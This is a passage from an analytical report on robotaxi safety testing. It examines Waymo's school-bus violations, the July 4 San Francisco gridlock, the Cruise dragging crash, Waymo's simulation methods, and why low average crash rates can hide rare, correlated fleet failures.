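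Waymo's monitoring of its cars on the road picked up one that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove on too early. In October, its engineers traced a rise in such events to the new release. They installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December and listed 12 citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district provided seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, but two or three more violations followed. A report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one that had a different cause (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). On 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a Waymo car with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan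 whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

This failure was foreseeable, although as far as anyone outside Waymo can tell, nobody had specified it as a test scenario. It closely resembles the earlier example of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which a remote operator wrongly tells a stationary robotaxi that it may go. A tester could include wrong answers from remote staff as a parameter. Testing the driving software on its own will not show what happens when a person gives it bad advice, however many runs the tester does.

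In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports the agency as saying that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the total is not public. The fix could still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the periods before and after it differ in length. Suppose the count covers nine weeks with the fault, with one incident a week, and 30 weeks of school after the fix, with one every three weeks. There would be 9 incidents before the fix and 10 after it, even though the fix had cut the weekly rate by two-thirds. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

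Waymo also argues that its cars do better around school buses than people do. In the January incident, five human drivers passed the same bus. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that human drivers in Austin used to commit over 10,000 violations a year. Waymo had at least two dozen by late January. Comparing the two requires knowing what share of the vehicles that meet Austin's school buses are Waymos. If it is well under 1%, Waymo's record may be no better than that of human drivers.

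### Crowds and fireworks on 4 July

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. As the crowd left, Waymo's cars blocked junctions and left some drivers stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. At least two of the cars drove over lit fireworks, though nobody was hurt. One had passengers in it, and the other, which was empty, caught fire.

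Waymo declined to say how many cars were affected. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) puts the number in the dozens, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) gives about one dozen. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", but Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled with the growing crowds even before the fireworks began. Both accounts can be true, since a traffic jam can trap robotaxis, which then make the jam worse. Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo, but Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) also mentions the large number of private cars.

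Most of the factors that combined that night had appeared before, at least in some form.

| Factor on 4 July | Earlier warning |
|---|---|
| Very large crowd; bridge closed to traffic | Both came with a planned event |
| Phone service failed, and cars may have been unable to reach remote assistants | In the December 2025 blackout, a backlog of requests delayed help for stopped cars |
| Stopped robotaxis blocked the street | First responders complained of this at a public hearing in March 2026 |
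| Lit fireworks lay in the road | Illegal fireworks are usual on this date; a crowd with fireworks burned a Waymo in February 2024 |
| Cars ran out of charge while idling | None reported |

The clearest warning came when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) described Waymos that stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the junction. Waymo acknowledged a backlog in a statement quoted by Hoodline (2025). City supervisors later asked when Waymo would increase its capacity to respond, according to a hearing summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

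Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few if 100 cars get stuck at once. But 36 assistants spending five minutes on each car would have dealt with all 100 in 15 minutes, so the hours of delay must have had other causes as well, such as lost connections, cars that needed help again after a few metres, or streets too full for any car to move.

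An expert could have foreseen this failure and written down nearly every row of the table, but the usual scenario format would have made the failure hard to test. In nearly all the tests described so far, there is one ego vehicle and the simulator controls the other traffic. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo with a line of other Waymos waiting behind it instead of driving around it, while human drivers slowly realised that they had to pass the whole line. To reproduce that, a tester has to run many copies of the driving system in the same simulation, along with the phone network and the remote assistants.

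Waymo has not described a specific fix. It said it was looking for ways to make its service more resilient to major traffic disruptions, and pointed out that it had coped with World Cup matches and the NBA All-Star Weekend. Lurie asked the state to require every operator to prove, before deployment, that its cars are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns.

### Few cases were hard to foresee

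Other failures from 2026 look similar. SlashGear mentions that Waymo recalled software after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, and that it paused motorway trips while engineers improved how the cars handle construction zones. In Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a passenger in Miami says roadworks led a Waymo to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked hard and blocked a motorway slip road for 45 minutes. Floods, roadworks and the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) would all come up in a competent hazard workshop.

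An older crash is a better candidate for the hard-to-foresee class. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was Waymo's main rival at the time. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres. Few experts would have listed a pedestrian thrown into the car's path by another vehicle. The dragging was easier to foresee, because analysts using STPA would have asked when it is unsafe to pull over after a crash, and having someone under the car is a fairly obvious case.

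Hindsight makes this sorting unreliable. Once a failure has a name, such as "wrong answer from a remote assistant", it seems obvious that somebody should have thought of it. A fair test would be to have experts write their lists first, then compare the lists with the next year's failures.

It can also be unclear whether the car failed. In January 2026, a child got out of a car queuing near a school in Santa Monica and ran into the road from between two vehicles. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and that she had minor injuries. Almost every expert includes a hidden pedestrian like this in their scenarios. With a one-second response and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car at that speed needs about 12 metres to stop, so whether the Waymo failed depends on how far away she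 was when she came into view. Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit her and that, according to its model, an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB was still investigating.

### How Waymo looks for failures first

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes one of Waymo's testing methods. Engineers collect dangerous situations from human crash records, Waymo's own test driving, and experts who know the vehicle and its ODD. They simulate these situations, partly with sensor data recorded on a test track, and compare how well the system and NIEON, the attentive reference driver mentioned earlier, avoid collisions and serious injuries. In a related Waymo study of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the system prevented 75% of the collisions when it replaced the driver who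 had not started the conflict, while NIEON prevented 62.5%.

These collision-avoidance tests cover conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent evasive action. A car that passes a school bus creates the danger itself, and one that blocks an ambulance may have nothing to evade. Waymo's cars could therefore have passed every one of these tests and still failed at the school bus, the emergency scene and the fireworks show, so the results are no evidence about those three problems. Waymo also runs other kinds of tests.

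The World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, is meant for stranger situations. It is a neural network, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates artificial camera and lidar data. An engineer can request a tornado or an elephant in ordinary words, even if Waymo's cars have never recorded one. The designers of the CARLA catalogue described earlier could not do that. But an engineer still has to think of each situation, and it is difficult to check whether the artificial lidar data resembles real data.

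Neither the paper on collision avoidance nor the announcement of the World Model reports a failure that engineers found in testing and then confirmed on a track or a road. Waymo may have found many such failures and repaired them before release without telling anyone. Outsiders mostly see the failures that its tests missed, so they can't judge what share the tests catch.

### Low crash rates and repeated failures

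None of this contradicts Waymo's good crash record. Besides the comparisons described at the start, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found in 2025 that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles. (Waymo's chief safety officer used "12 times fewer" in the statement on the school-bus recall, which is the same reduction.)

Insurance claims provide a somewhat different check because they do not rely on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million miles of Waymo driving. TidBITS (2025) reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims, which were 88% and 92% below the human rates. Human drivers would therefore have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Two injury claims are too few to give a precise estimate, but the reduction was probably between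 71% and 99%. One of the injury claims arose when a driver fleeing the police ran a red light and hit the Waymo.

A fleet can have few crashes and still fail repeatedly in unusual scenes, partly because most of those failures do not end in a crash. Waymo, for example, reported no collisions in its school-bus recall. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes, the patient may die, but the death will not appear in any comparison of crash rates.

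Even failures that cause crashes hardly affect the average crash rate if the situation is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that vehicles encounter ten emergency scenes per million miles, and that the robotaxi crashes in 1% of them and human drivers in 0.1%. The scenes then add 0.1 crashes per million miles for the robotaxi and 0.01 for people. In the independent study mentioned at the start, the overall rates were 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for people. A fleet could therefore crash ten times as often as people at emergency scenes and still have 68% fewer crashes overall.

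Robotaxis also tend to fail together because they share software. A human driver who misreads a bus's signals usually affects only one bus, while the August release put the same fault into more than 3,000 cars. On 4 July, cars with the same software got stuck in the same few streets at the same time. The average per million miles is the same whether 30 cars are stranded on 30 different nights or all on one night, though only the second case is likely to trap a fire engine. Shared software also makes repairs faster, and Waymo updated every affected car in less than two weeks.
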